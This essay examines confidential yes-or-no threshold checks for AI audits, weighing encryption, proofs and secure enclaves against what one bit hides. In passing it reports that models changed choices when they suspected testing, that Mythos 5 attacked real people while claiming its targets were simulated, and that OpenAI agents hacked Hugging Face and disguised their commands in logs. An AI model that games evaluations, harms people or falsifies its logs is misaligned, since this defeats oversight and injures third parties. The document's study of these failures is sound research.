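A model that considers whether it is in a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour, and there is little evidence on how often it does. In an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and criticizes the company for offering almost no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic had already listed among the limitations of its August *Risk Report* (2026) that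 such awareness may be more common than it believes.

Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. After Mythos 5 attacked real people during an AISI test, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated the incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In simulated repeats, the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

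A fail is therefore usually stronger evidence than a pass. A model that exceeds the limit has misbehaved too often under at least some conditions, while a pass shows only that the model behaved well enough in a situation it may have recognized as a test.

Evaluators with access to the model can try to correct for this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites researchers who made a model act more as it would in ordinary use by altering its internal activity. A developer could run the test with and without such a change and submit the higher failure rate. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

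Unlike that evaluator, a regulator that receives only one bit can't read what the model wrote, so it wouldn't know that it had a reason to distrust the answer. It could ask for a second threshold check, on the share of runs in which the model considered that it might be in a test. For Mythos 5.2 in AISI's test, the second check would return "exceeds" at any limit below 96%.

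## The cost of computing the metric confidentially

A garbled circuit can compare two numbers with about 2 kilobytes of messages, but someone has to produce the numbers first. This is hardest when the regulator's test questions and the developer's model weights are both secret. The model has to answer the questions to get a score, but neither side will give the other what it needs to run the test.

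Suppose a regulator has 1,000 secret multiple-choice questions, each 128 tokens long, and wants to know whether a model with 8 billion parameters answers more than a certain number correctly. The two sides first have to run the model on every question. A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads, so this takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations. The number of correct answers fits in 10 bits, so comparing it with the threshold takes 10 AND gates.

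Running the model by secure two-party computation would also involve a huge number of comparisons. *MOAI* (2026), a paper on encrypted inference, reports that each of the 32 layers of Meta's Llama-3-8B applies a nonlinear function similar to ReLU to 14,336 numbers for each token. That makes about 59 billion applications for the whole test. Li and colleagues point out that many functions of this kind reduce to secure comparisons, so the comparison with the regulator's limit would add one to tens of billions of others.

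### Running the model under encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The regulator encrypts its questions and sends them to the developer. The developer keeps the weights on its own computers, runs the model on the encrypted questions, and returns encrypted answers that only the regulator can decrypt.

Each multiplication uses up some of an encrypted number's capacity for further multiplications, so the computer has to restore that capacity regularly with a slow operation called bootstrapping. *Cerium* (2025) counts 5,890 bootstraps for a single pass of Llama-3-8B over a 128-token prompt. On one B200, a recent Nvidia graphics processor (GPU), the encrypted pass took 241 seconds, about 12,000 times as long as the unencrypted pass, which took 0.02 seconds.

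Newer systems are faster. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports about 6 minutes for a 128-token input on one H100, an older Nvidia GPU. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) reports 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 21.6 seconds on eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs. At 94.5 seconds per question, or about 0.7 seconds per token, the 1,000 questions would take 26 hours.

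These times cover only the first token of the answer, which is enough for multiple choice, but a longer answer requires another encrypted pass for each additional token. The times in *MOAI* add up to about 24 seconds per layer for a single token, or 13 minutes for all 32 layers. At that rate, 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each would take nearly five years on one GPU. Most of the time goes into multiplying by the weights. Finding the most likely of 128,256 possible next tokens takes 2.5 seconds, or 0.3% of the total, even though it requires far more comparisons than a threshold check.

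*Cachemir* (2026) addresses this problem by reusing stored results from earlier tokens. Its largest test model is also Llama-3-8B, which is far smaller than the 400-billion-parameter models that developers already offer.

In secure two-party computation, the two sides instead split every intermediate value into random shares and work on it together. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that much of the overhead comes from the messages between them. *FuseFSS* (2026) tests function secret sharing, whose matching keys make comparisons fast online but slow to prepare. With BERT-large, an older language model with about 340 million parameters, processing one 128-token text takes 3 seconds, 2.4 gigabytes of messages and 37 gigabytes of keys, which are the largest overhead. The messages alone come to about 19 megabytes per token, roughly 9,000 times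 as much data as a garbled comparison needs.

### Grading under encryption

With homomorphic encryption as described so far, the regulator decrypts every answer, so it learns the whole score. To learn only one bit, it would have to let the developer's computers grade the answers and compare the total with the limit while everything is still encrypted. A simple grader can require much less computation than the model.

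An October 2026 system called SealCall gives an idea of the cost. Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks*, designed it for companies that want an outside service to check their AI agents' actions without seeing their customers' data. It works as follows:

1. Before the agent takes an action, such as sending an email, trusted software on the customer's side turns the task, the proposed action and the relevant history into a list of 256 numbers.
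2. The software encrypts the list and sends it to the service.
3. The service calculates how similar the encrypted list is to each of 16 encrypted examples of unsafe actions.
4. The customer's software decrypts the 16 similarities, takes the highest and blocks the action if it reaches a threshold.

The encrypted scoring took 0.176 seconds per action on one processor thread, compared with 19 microseconds without encryption. Each check sent about 0.46 megabytes in total. The encrypted and unencrypted versions made the same decision in all 760 comparisons. A regulator that graded 1,000 model outputs this way would need about three minutes and half a gigabyte of messages, not counting the time to prepare the lists.

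SealCall is this fast because it encrypts only short lists of numbers. The customer runs the language model that helps create these lists, finds the highest similarity, and compares it with the threshold, all without encryption. In a threshold check, the developer would take the customer's role and see all 16 similarities for every output. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can submit arbitrary lists could use the similarities to reconstruct the examples, so the regulator's grading criteria wouldn't stay secret from the developer.

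The grader also makes too many mistakes for a strict limit. On 1,252 recorded actions, SealCall reached an F1 score of 0.840, which combines the share of unsafe actions it caught with the share of its alarms that were right (1 is perfect). At that setting it flagged 11.2% of safe actions as unsafe, so a model that never misbehaved would appear to have a failure rate of about 11% and fail a limit of 5%. Ordinary logistic regression had a higher F1 score on the same data (0.913), and it ran faster under encryption in a separate test of one model of each kind.

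### Proving the answers

Homomorphic encryption doesn't show that the developer ran the right model. Luo and colleagues warn that a malicious server could return a valid encrypted message that contains a false score. A zero-knowledge proof can rule this out, but the developer has to see the questions to run the model, so the regulator can use each question only once.

Until recently, such proofs were too slow for large models. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, and another that needed 803 seconds per pass for one with 13 billion. Even for small models, proofs can still be slow without specialized software and a GPU. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), the proof for 16 tokens with GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters, took 104 seconds on 32 processor threads.

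In *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), Anthropic and its academic partners presented FlashProve, which they tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. About 17 billion of these are active for any one token. They suggest that such proofs could help verify whether developers comply with limits on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives these figures:

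- One H100 can prove about 110 tokens per second.
- A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads.
- Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests.
- Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most likely one to follow a given text. That suits multiple-choice questions, but many safety tests examine long replies in which the model chooses some tokens at random. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, points out that FlashProve can check every token of a stored reply, but only by a looser standard. This looser check doesn't cover the random choices, and it accepts a truncated reply as a complete one. A developer could exploit this by cutting off replies before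 they become harmful.

Solberg's own system, Sable, covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the model stops. On one GPU, it proves 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds, for about 6 cents. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. However, Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal them all, so Solberg recommends the system for models whose weights are already public.

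Like zkLLMPoT, both systems prove results for a rounded version of the model. Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model picks the same most likely token as the original in 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version disagrees with its original in 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. The effect on a test score can be smaller. Two other models that Solberg converted scored within 1.6 percentage points of their originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. A difference of that size could still change the result for a model one point from the limit.

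### Running the test in a secure enclave

A secure enclave keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside the processor. Because it doesn't have to calculate with encrypted numbers, it runs at nearly normal speed. The hardware creates a new memory key each time the enclave starts and destroys the key when it stops, so the machine's owner can't read the data by inspecting the memory.

Both parties also need to know what the enclave will do with their data. The manufacturer builds unique secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The chip uses this key to sign a hash of all the software loaded in the enclave. In a process called attestation, each party checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the software it expects. It uploads its data only if the hashes match. Someone also has to check that the expected software is harmless, ideally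 by building it from public source code and confirming that the result has the same hash.

In November 2026, Trask, Messing and colleagues reported in *Double Blind Evals* what they call a world-first test of a proprietary AI model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on another organization's secret questions. MLCommons, a consortium that develops benchmarks, supplied reserve prompts that no model had ever processed, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI, a non-profit institute for AI auditing, ran the evaluation. In a separate test, Singapore's AI safety institute tried to get the same model to produce content that would be harmful in Singapore.

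The participants used software called PySyft from the non-profit OpenMined. The procedure has seven steps:

1. The model's owner gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers the prompts and the evaluation code.
2. One of them rents a machine and starts the enclave. This gives it no special power except to switch the enclave off.
3. Both request the signed hash and check it.
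4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model and the test to develop against.
5. Both upload their real data and code through encrypted connections.
6. Each reviews the other's code. Either side can black out parts of its own code if software confirms that those parts only use approved functions, none of which can send data out.
7. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to one or both of them.

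Trask and colleagues put the enclave's extra computation at less than 5%. They took that figure from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post about the H100, the GPU they used, and didn't measure it in the pilot. Even if the real overhead were several times higher, the enclave would use far less computation than encryption or proofs.

In the standard design, only summary statistics leave the enclave. In the test with MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark, AVERI also received the model's outputs, which its staff decrypted and graded. AVERI therefore learned far more than one bit. Trask and colleagues didn't publish the model's score or the number of prompts.

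Both sides have to trust the chip makers, Intel and NVIDIA in this pilot, and assume that they won't collude with the cloud provider. Google owned the model, ran the cloud service and operated the service that verified the attestation, so AVERI relied on Google to verify the protection that hid its prompts from Google. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this arrangement requires more trust in Google and plan to improve it.

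They also name several other obstacles:

- Google's model depends on proprietary code that the team could not replace within the project, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Outsiders can read the source code of the enclave's operating system but can't rebuild the exact version that ran, because the process uses private signing keys.
- The pilot used a single GPU, while the largest models need many machines with encrypted connections between them.
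- The main bottleneck was the human work of negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code.

The pilot was still a large advance on OpenMined's 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute, which ran GPT-2, an old model, on five rows of test data.

Trask and colleagues also explain how an enclave solves the millionaires' problem. One millionaire starts an enclave with open-source software that accepts two bank balances, announces whose is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Both check the signed hash and then upload their balances. The enclave compares the numbers as an ordinary computer would, so it doesn't use a garbled circuit.

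A threshold check at the end of a double-blind evaluation would therefore need only one more line of code. The regulator would upload its secret limit with its questions, and the program would release only "exceeds" or "does not exceed" instead of the score. This would not noticeably increase the running time. However, the grading would also have to happen inside the enclave. AVERI's staff couldn't have read the outputs, so the program would need an answer key or a second AI model to grade them.

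### An enclave that also checks the deployed model

The enclave's overhead can be much higher on other hardware. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B in an Amazon enclave that doesn't support GPUs. They used 500 prompts from each of three tests, which measured knowledge, summarization and toxic replies.

| | Enclave, no GPU | Same number of cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
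| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on the knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Running the test in the enclave cost 48 times as much as running it on the GPU. Most of the increase came from using an ordinary processor, which alone made the test about 22 times as expensive. The enclave slowed the processor by only 10%, but it required renting a machine twice as large, because part of the machine has to stay outside the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a finished system with suitable GPUs could reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

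Their design also connects the tested model to the deployed one. The enclave publishes a signed record that ties one overall result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. Customers later send their prompts to another enclave, which loads the developer's model only if its hash matches the one in the record. For a threshold check, the first enclave could publish one bit instead of the full result.

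### How enclaves fail

An enclave protects secrets only as long as its hardware does, and researchers have broken enclaves in several ways. Schnabl and colleagues cite three kinds of attack:

- Side-channel attacks infer secrets from outward signs, such as how long an operation takes.
- Active attacks interfere with the enclave while it runs.
- Memory aliasing makes two addresses lead to the same physical memory, which can get around the protection.

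Once a weakness becomes known, users can refuse to send data to enclaves that run affected software, but this doesn't help with secrets that have already leaked.

Whoever houses the machine has physical access to it, which makes attacks easier. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the H100's stated security guarantees exclude sophisticated physical attacks. The regulator's questions are therefore at greater risk in the developer's own data centre. Housing the machine with the regulator instead puts the developer's weights at risk, and these are worth far more than the score the developer wants to hide.

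The two sides could run the test on enclaves from several manufacturers and compare the results. Schnabl and colleagues note that this makes a false result harder to produce, but a single broken enclave could then leak the model or the questions.

Some developers may build enclaves for their own purposes. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, which announces a report with the security company Pattern Labs, lists protecting model weights as one of two main reasons to use them. Regulators could then use those enclaves instead of paying for new ones.

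### The bill for one audit

The table applies these figures to the test with 1,000 questions of 128 tokens each. The models differ because no one has tested all the methods on the same model.

| Step | Model | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparison by bisection | Any | 4 bits on average for uniform numbers, at most 64 |
| Comparison by garbled circuit | Any | About 2 kilobytes and less than a second |
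| Test by homomorphic encryption | Llama-3-8B | 26 hours on one H100 |
| Test by two-party computation | BERT-large | 50 minutes on two GPUs, 2.4 terabytes of messages and 37 terabytes of keys |
| Test with zero-knowledge proofs | Llama 4 Maverick | 3.2 hours on one H100 and 19 gigabytes of proofs |
| Test in an enclave without a GPU | Llama-3.1-8B | 19 hours and about $7 |
| Test in an enclave with a GPU | Llama-3-8B | About 21 seconds |

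The figure for proofs assumes that each question takes as long as a full 1,024-token request, and includes the 39 minutes for the commitment. The last row adds 5% to *Cerium*'s time for an unencrypted pass on a B200, although NVIDIA's overhead figure is for the H100. None of the rows includes grading or human work.

If the regulator and the developer accept average-case privacy and replace the garbled circuit with bisection, they save at most about 2 kilobytes of messages and one second. That second is 0.001% of the time it takes to compute the metric with homomorphic encryption, 0.009% with proofs and 0.03% with two-party computation. The 2 kilobytes are less than a billionth of the data that two-party computation sends.

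With an enclave, the relaxation saves nothing, because there is no cryptographic comparison to replace. The saving could reach 5% of the running time if the parties took the score out of a GPU enclave and used a garbled circuit over a slow connection to compare it with the threshold, but they would have no reason to do this. Including one hour of legal work in the total time would reduce the share to 0.03%.

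A developer that evaluates its models anyway might argue that the resources used for the test shouldn't count toward the check. Bisection would then save nearly all the data that the check itself requires, but that is only 2 kilobytes.

The parties could save more time by accepting a leak while computing the score. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a system that commits to all of a model's intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, then opens a small sample for checking. An older zero-knowledge system took 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters. But a sample can miss an incorrect step, and every check reveals some of the weights.

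Most of that saving seems to come from checking less of the calculation. Sable checks all of it and gives up the zero-knowledge property, yet Solberg finds that FlashProve takes about as long per token and active parameter as Sable does on models that use all their parameters for every token. The comparison is rough because the two systems ran on different GPUs and with texts of different lengths, but it provides no evidence that revealing some of the weights makes a complete proof much faster.

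## When a regulator could use a yes-or-no answer

A threshold check gives the regulator a single yes-or-no answer, regardless of how the two sides produce the metric. The first of the five premises is that the regulator can act on that answer, which depends partly on what the law already lets it demand.

### What authorities can already demand

The EU has the strongest powers. Annex XI of the AI Act requires a developer's technical documentation for a general-purpose model to state the computing resources used to train it, and the Commission's AI Office can request this documentation. If the documents don't settle a question, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself, through an interface or with access to the source code. A developer that ignores a request or supplies false information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

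In return, Article 78 requires authorities to keep trade secrets and source code confidential. They may ask only for data they strictly need, and must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it. The Commission can therefore get the exact compute figure, and the developer relies on a legal duty of confidentiality instead of a cryptographic protocol.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" but not their training compute. It exempts the incident reports from the state's public records law, and officials who pass them on to other agencies have to consider the risk to trade secrets.

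The incident rule works a little like a threshold check, and it has already given a "no" that was correct under the law but misleading. In July 2026, roughly 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, note that the attack didn't trigger mandatory reporting. The law defines critical incidents narrowly, around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

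The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026, would add audit requirements for frontier developers. An auditor could then examine both a number and the evidence behind it.

### What a regulator gains by not holding the number

Even a regulator entitled to the figure might prefer not to hold it, because nobody can steal or leak the figure from a regulator that never had it. Attackers already target outside evaluators. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either incident, but it considered both near-misses and increased its spending on security.

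People also change jobs, and an official who has seen a company's training compute will still know it after moving to a competitor. Among the contributors to the Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others, one has since joined Anthropic, one OpenAI, and one California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Nothing suggests that any of them took confidential figures with them.

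However, the protection covers only the metric. An inspector who has to confirm that the metric is genuine will see training records, test logs or source code, most of which are more sensitive than the metric itself.

### What one bit leaves out

Most obviously, a yes-or-no answer hides how far a value is from the limit. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a less certain assessment, with a central estimate just below 2 and a statement that exceeding 2 was plausible. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". A threshold check with a limit of 2 would have returned "does not exceed"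 for a factor of 1.97, just as it would for 1.2.

A yes-or-no answer also hides the trend. If the factor were 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 and 1.97 in four successive quarters, the regulator would get the same answer four times. If it saw the values, it would expect the next one to pass the limit and could prepare. It could recover some of the trend by adding limits at 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75, but each extra limit reveals more about the factor.

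A regulator that receives only a yes-or-no answer also can't judge the method behind it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker one, automating research and development. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, but the survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. METR would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone, but it agreed because more evidence, including its own tests, had appeared since the model's release. A regulator told only "does not exceed" would have received the right answer without learning that Anthropic's evidence for it was weak.

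For some metrics, the answer depends on the method. In November 2026, METR published its own estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks than it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the team thought the pace had about doubled, but according to Brinsa, they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

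A limit of 2 falls inside all of these ranges. A zero-knowledge proof could show that Anthropic had applied an agreed formula correctly to its real benchmark scores, but a different formula could still change the answer from "yes" to "no". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how easily such answers can be disputed. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

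### What outside auditors have lacked

For its November estimate, METR could use internal data that Anthropic shared between 12 August and 29 October. This included training metrics and the benchmark results of models the company hadn't released, and METR could also put questions to Anthropic's researchers. The main restriction was on what METR could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

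METR could share its main conclusions and list which important evidence it was and wasn't allowed to discuss. The public was therefore in a similar position to a regulator that has received a yes-or-no answer, with the important difference that someone independent had examined the evidence.

Redactions sometimes matter less. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the report notes otherwise, none of these companies redacted information important to its conclusions.

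In the Hugging Face case, the investigators had less time and a narrower scope. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven agreed questions, and OpenAI set the date range and could redact any non-public information. The scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes, and related incidents before and after the attack. Goyal and colleagues add that the investigators could not query the main model involved.

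The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted to a shared message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

The investigators also needed to return twice. OpenAI had originally planned a single two-day visit, but the first draft raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, so the investigators went back for two more days. After the second draft noted gaps, OpenAI provided a fuller set of transcripts for a third visit. The investigators learned only then that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent.

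A threshold check would have been of little use here, because the investigators wanted to know what the agents had done, how they had cooperated and why they had joined an attack they recognized as outside their task. The logs were also partly false. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had disguised some of their commands as different ones. The changes were small, but an automatic count of forbidden commands could have missed them, and a cryptographic comparison would then have used the wrong total.

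### Developers' fears and auditors' objections

Developers have a reasonable case for withholding information. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Its answer is to give evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

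A threshold check is attractive to a company with that worry because it fixes in advance what will be disclosed, whereas redactions are negotiated after the auditors have written their report. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI let METR publish thirty of the more than one hundred verbatim snippets of the agents' reasoning in the private report, and removed some quantitative details.

Critics object to letting developers control the evidence. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes a September proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies,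 replied that if a company keeps that right, "you've already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, a law professor, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

By that standard, a threshold check is worse than a redacted report, since nobody outside the company sees the evidence. Chiodo considers even documents insufficient, because auditors mainly need to talk to people. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own metrics and criteria instead of validating the company's, which is hard if both sides have to fix the metric before the check begins.

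They also suggest ways to protect secrets without reducing the audit to a yes-or-no answer. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or an AI system could summarize material that is too sensitive to share. The public would get a redacted report, while the company's board and in some cases a regulator would get the full version.

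I think the critics are right about audits that have to find out what went wrong.

 A check on a number that both sides have already defined asks for much less.

### Which audits need access to the model

An auditor needs to see more of a model to answer some questions than others. Goyal and colleagues tested this by simulating auditors with small neural networks, called probes. They varied the probe's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the audited model it could see, and ran each combination 64 times.

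The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The second was to detect whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or its response to a different input. The first task used 1,650 small classifiers, and the second used 1,500. In the third, the probe had to recognize lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters.

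The table shows the drop in average error for the fairness gap and the gain in AUROC for the other two tasks. AUROC is the chance that the probe rates a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

| Task | More access to the model | More queries or transcripts | Larger probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fairness gap | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 | Error falls by 0.04–0.10, if the probe is fairly large | Error falls by 0.02–0.10 |
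| Manipulated responses | +0.08 from the raw score, +0.06 from the last hidden layer, +0.05 from the first | Little gain beyond about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Lies | +0.13 from the first hidden layer the probe sees, at most +0.01 from each further one | +0.17 without hidden layers, +0.06 with them | At most +0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

A failure rate, like the fairness gap, is an average of what the model does. An auditor can estimate it from outputs alone, given enough of them, so checking it against a threshold doesn't need to expose the model's internals.

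In the second task, a probe that saw only the classifier's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.50 however many queries it made and however large it was, because a substituted answer looks exactly like a real one. A regulator in a threshold check has even less information, since it gets one bit for the whole test instead of one per query. For assurance, it would need either access to the model or a proof that the committed model produced the outputs.

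Lie detection falls in between. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. But even a probe with full access and all the data, which scored 0.99 on the kind of lie it had trained on, averaged only 0.67 on other kinds. A regulator that used such a probe to measure a lying rate would need to know which kinds of lies the model tells, and couldn't learn that from a yes-or-no answer.

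### Where one bit is enough

A yes-or-no answer is most useful when a regulator or auditor would otherwise get no answer. Many auditors have no legal powers, and developers can't embed all of them. Anthropic has given a METR team access similar to an employee's, and works with the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of embedded evaluators like these with a larger group of outside auditors who have more independence but less access. The outside auditors could run threshold checks without being embedded. This would also avoid the friendships with staff that Chiodo fears will make embedded auditors reluctant to criticize.

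Public buyers are in a similar position. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments put audit requirements into their purchasing rules. A hospital authority could award a contract only if the model's failure rate is below an agreed limit. The authority needs to know whether the model qualifies, and a developer that doesn't want to be checked can decline to bid.

Rival developers and states have a better reason to withhold their figures from each other. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because it might help competitors accelerate, so Anthropic would be very unlikely to send a competitor that evidence to prove it was keeping to an agreed slowdown. If the agreement sets a public limit, each side can prove that it is below the limit without a secure comparison. If the agreement instead bars either side from getting too far ahead of the other, the limit depends on both sides' secret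 figures.

Suppose two states agree that neither will use more than 1.1 times as much compute as the other for its largest training run. They can verify this with two secure comparisons. In each, one state enters its own figure and the other enters 1.1 times its own.

The answers can reveal a lot, though. If one state used 7 × 10²⁵ operations and both checks pass, it learns that the other used between 6.4 and 7.7 × 10²⁵. If the agreement had allowed a factor of 2, the range would have been 3.5 to 14 × 10²⁵. The smaller the difference the agreement allows, the more each side learns when the checks pass, even if the protocol works perfectly. Rivals also have the most reason to enter false numbers and no common inspector to catch them.

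A regulator with a secret trigger for inspections doesn't have this last problem if it has the power to inspect. It also uses the yes-or-no answer only to decide where to look, so the answer doesn't need to prove a violation. Routine screening works the same way, whether the trigger is secret or public.

Suppose a regulator screens 200 models a year, of which 20 have a serious problem. The check flags 18 of these 20, and also 18 of the 180 sound models. The regulator then carries out 36 full inspections instead of 200, and finds a serious problem in half of them. In those 36 cases it gets the value, the margin and the method under the usual confidentiality rules. The developers of the other 164 models reveal only that their models passed.

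Two of the 164 shouldn't have passed. If the regulator also inspected eight of the 164 at random, it would have only about a 10% chance of finding at least one of the two. Random inspections are more useful for discouraging lies. A developer that enters a false number every quarter, and faces a 5% chance of inspection after each pass, has about a 19% chance of being inspected within a year. Whether that deters it depends on the penalty and on whether the inspectors would recognize the lie.

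Screening therefore suits agencies that already have inspectors. It would be less useful for generating evidence about AI risks for future policy, which is the purpose that Ziosi and the other Carnegie contributors see in Senate Bill 53. Legislators could learn from two hundred yes-or-no answers how many models crossed the present limit, but hardly anything about where to set the next one.

### Two precedents from Estonia

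Public bodies have used secure computation before, mostly to produce statistics. In 2015, researchers in Estonia wanted to know whether students who worked during their degrees were less likely to graduate on time. The tax authority knew who had worked and the education ministry knew who had graduated, but neither could freely share its records with the other. The researchers used a system called Sharemind, which splits each record into random shares and computes on those. They linked about ten million tax records with half a million education records and got their statistics without seeing any individual's data.

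The other Estonian project was closer to a threshold check. The government wanted a law requiring companies to declare their invoices so that the tax authority could look for VAT fraud. In 2013, the president vetoed the law, partly because it would have given the state so much confidential business information. The company behind Sharemind then built a prototype that analysed encrypted invoices and showed the tax authority only which companies looked suspicious.

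Parliament passed a revised law instead. Since November 2014, Estonian companies have had to declare their larger invoices to the tax authority in readable form.
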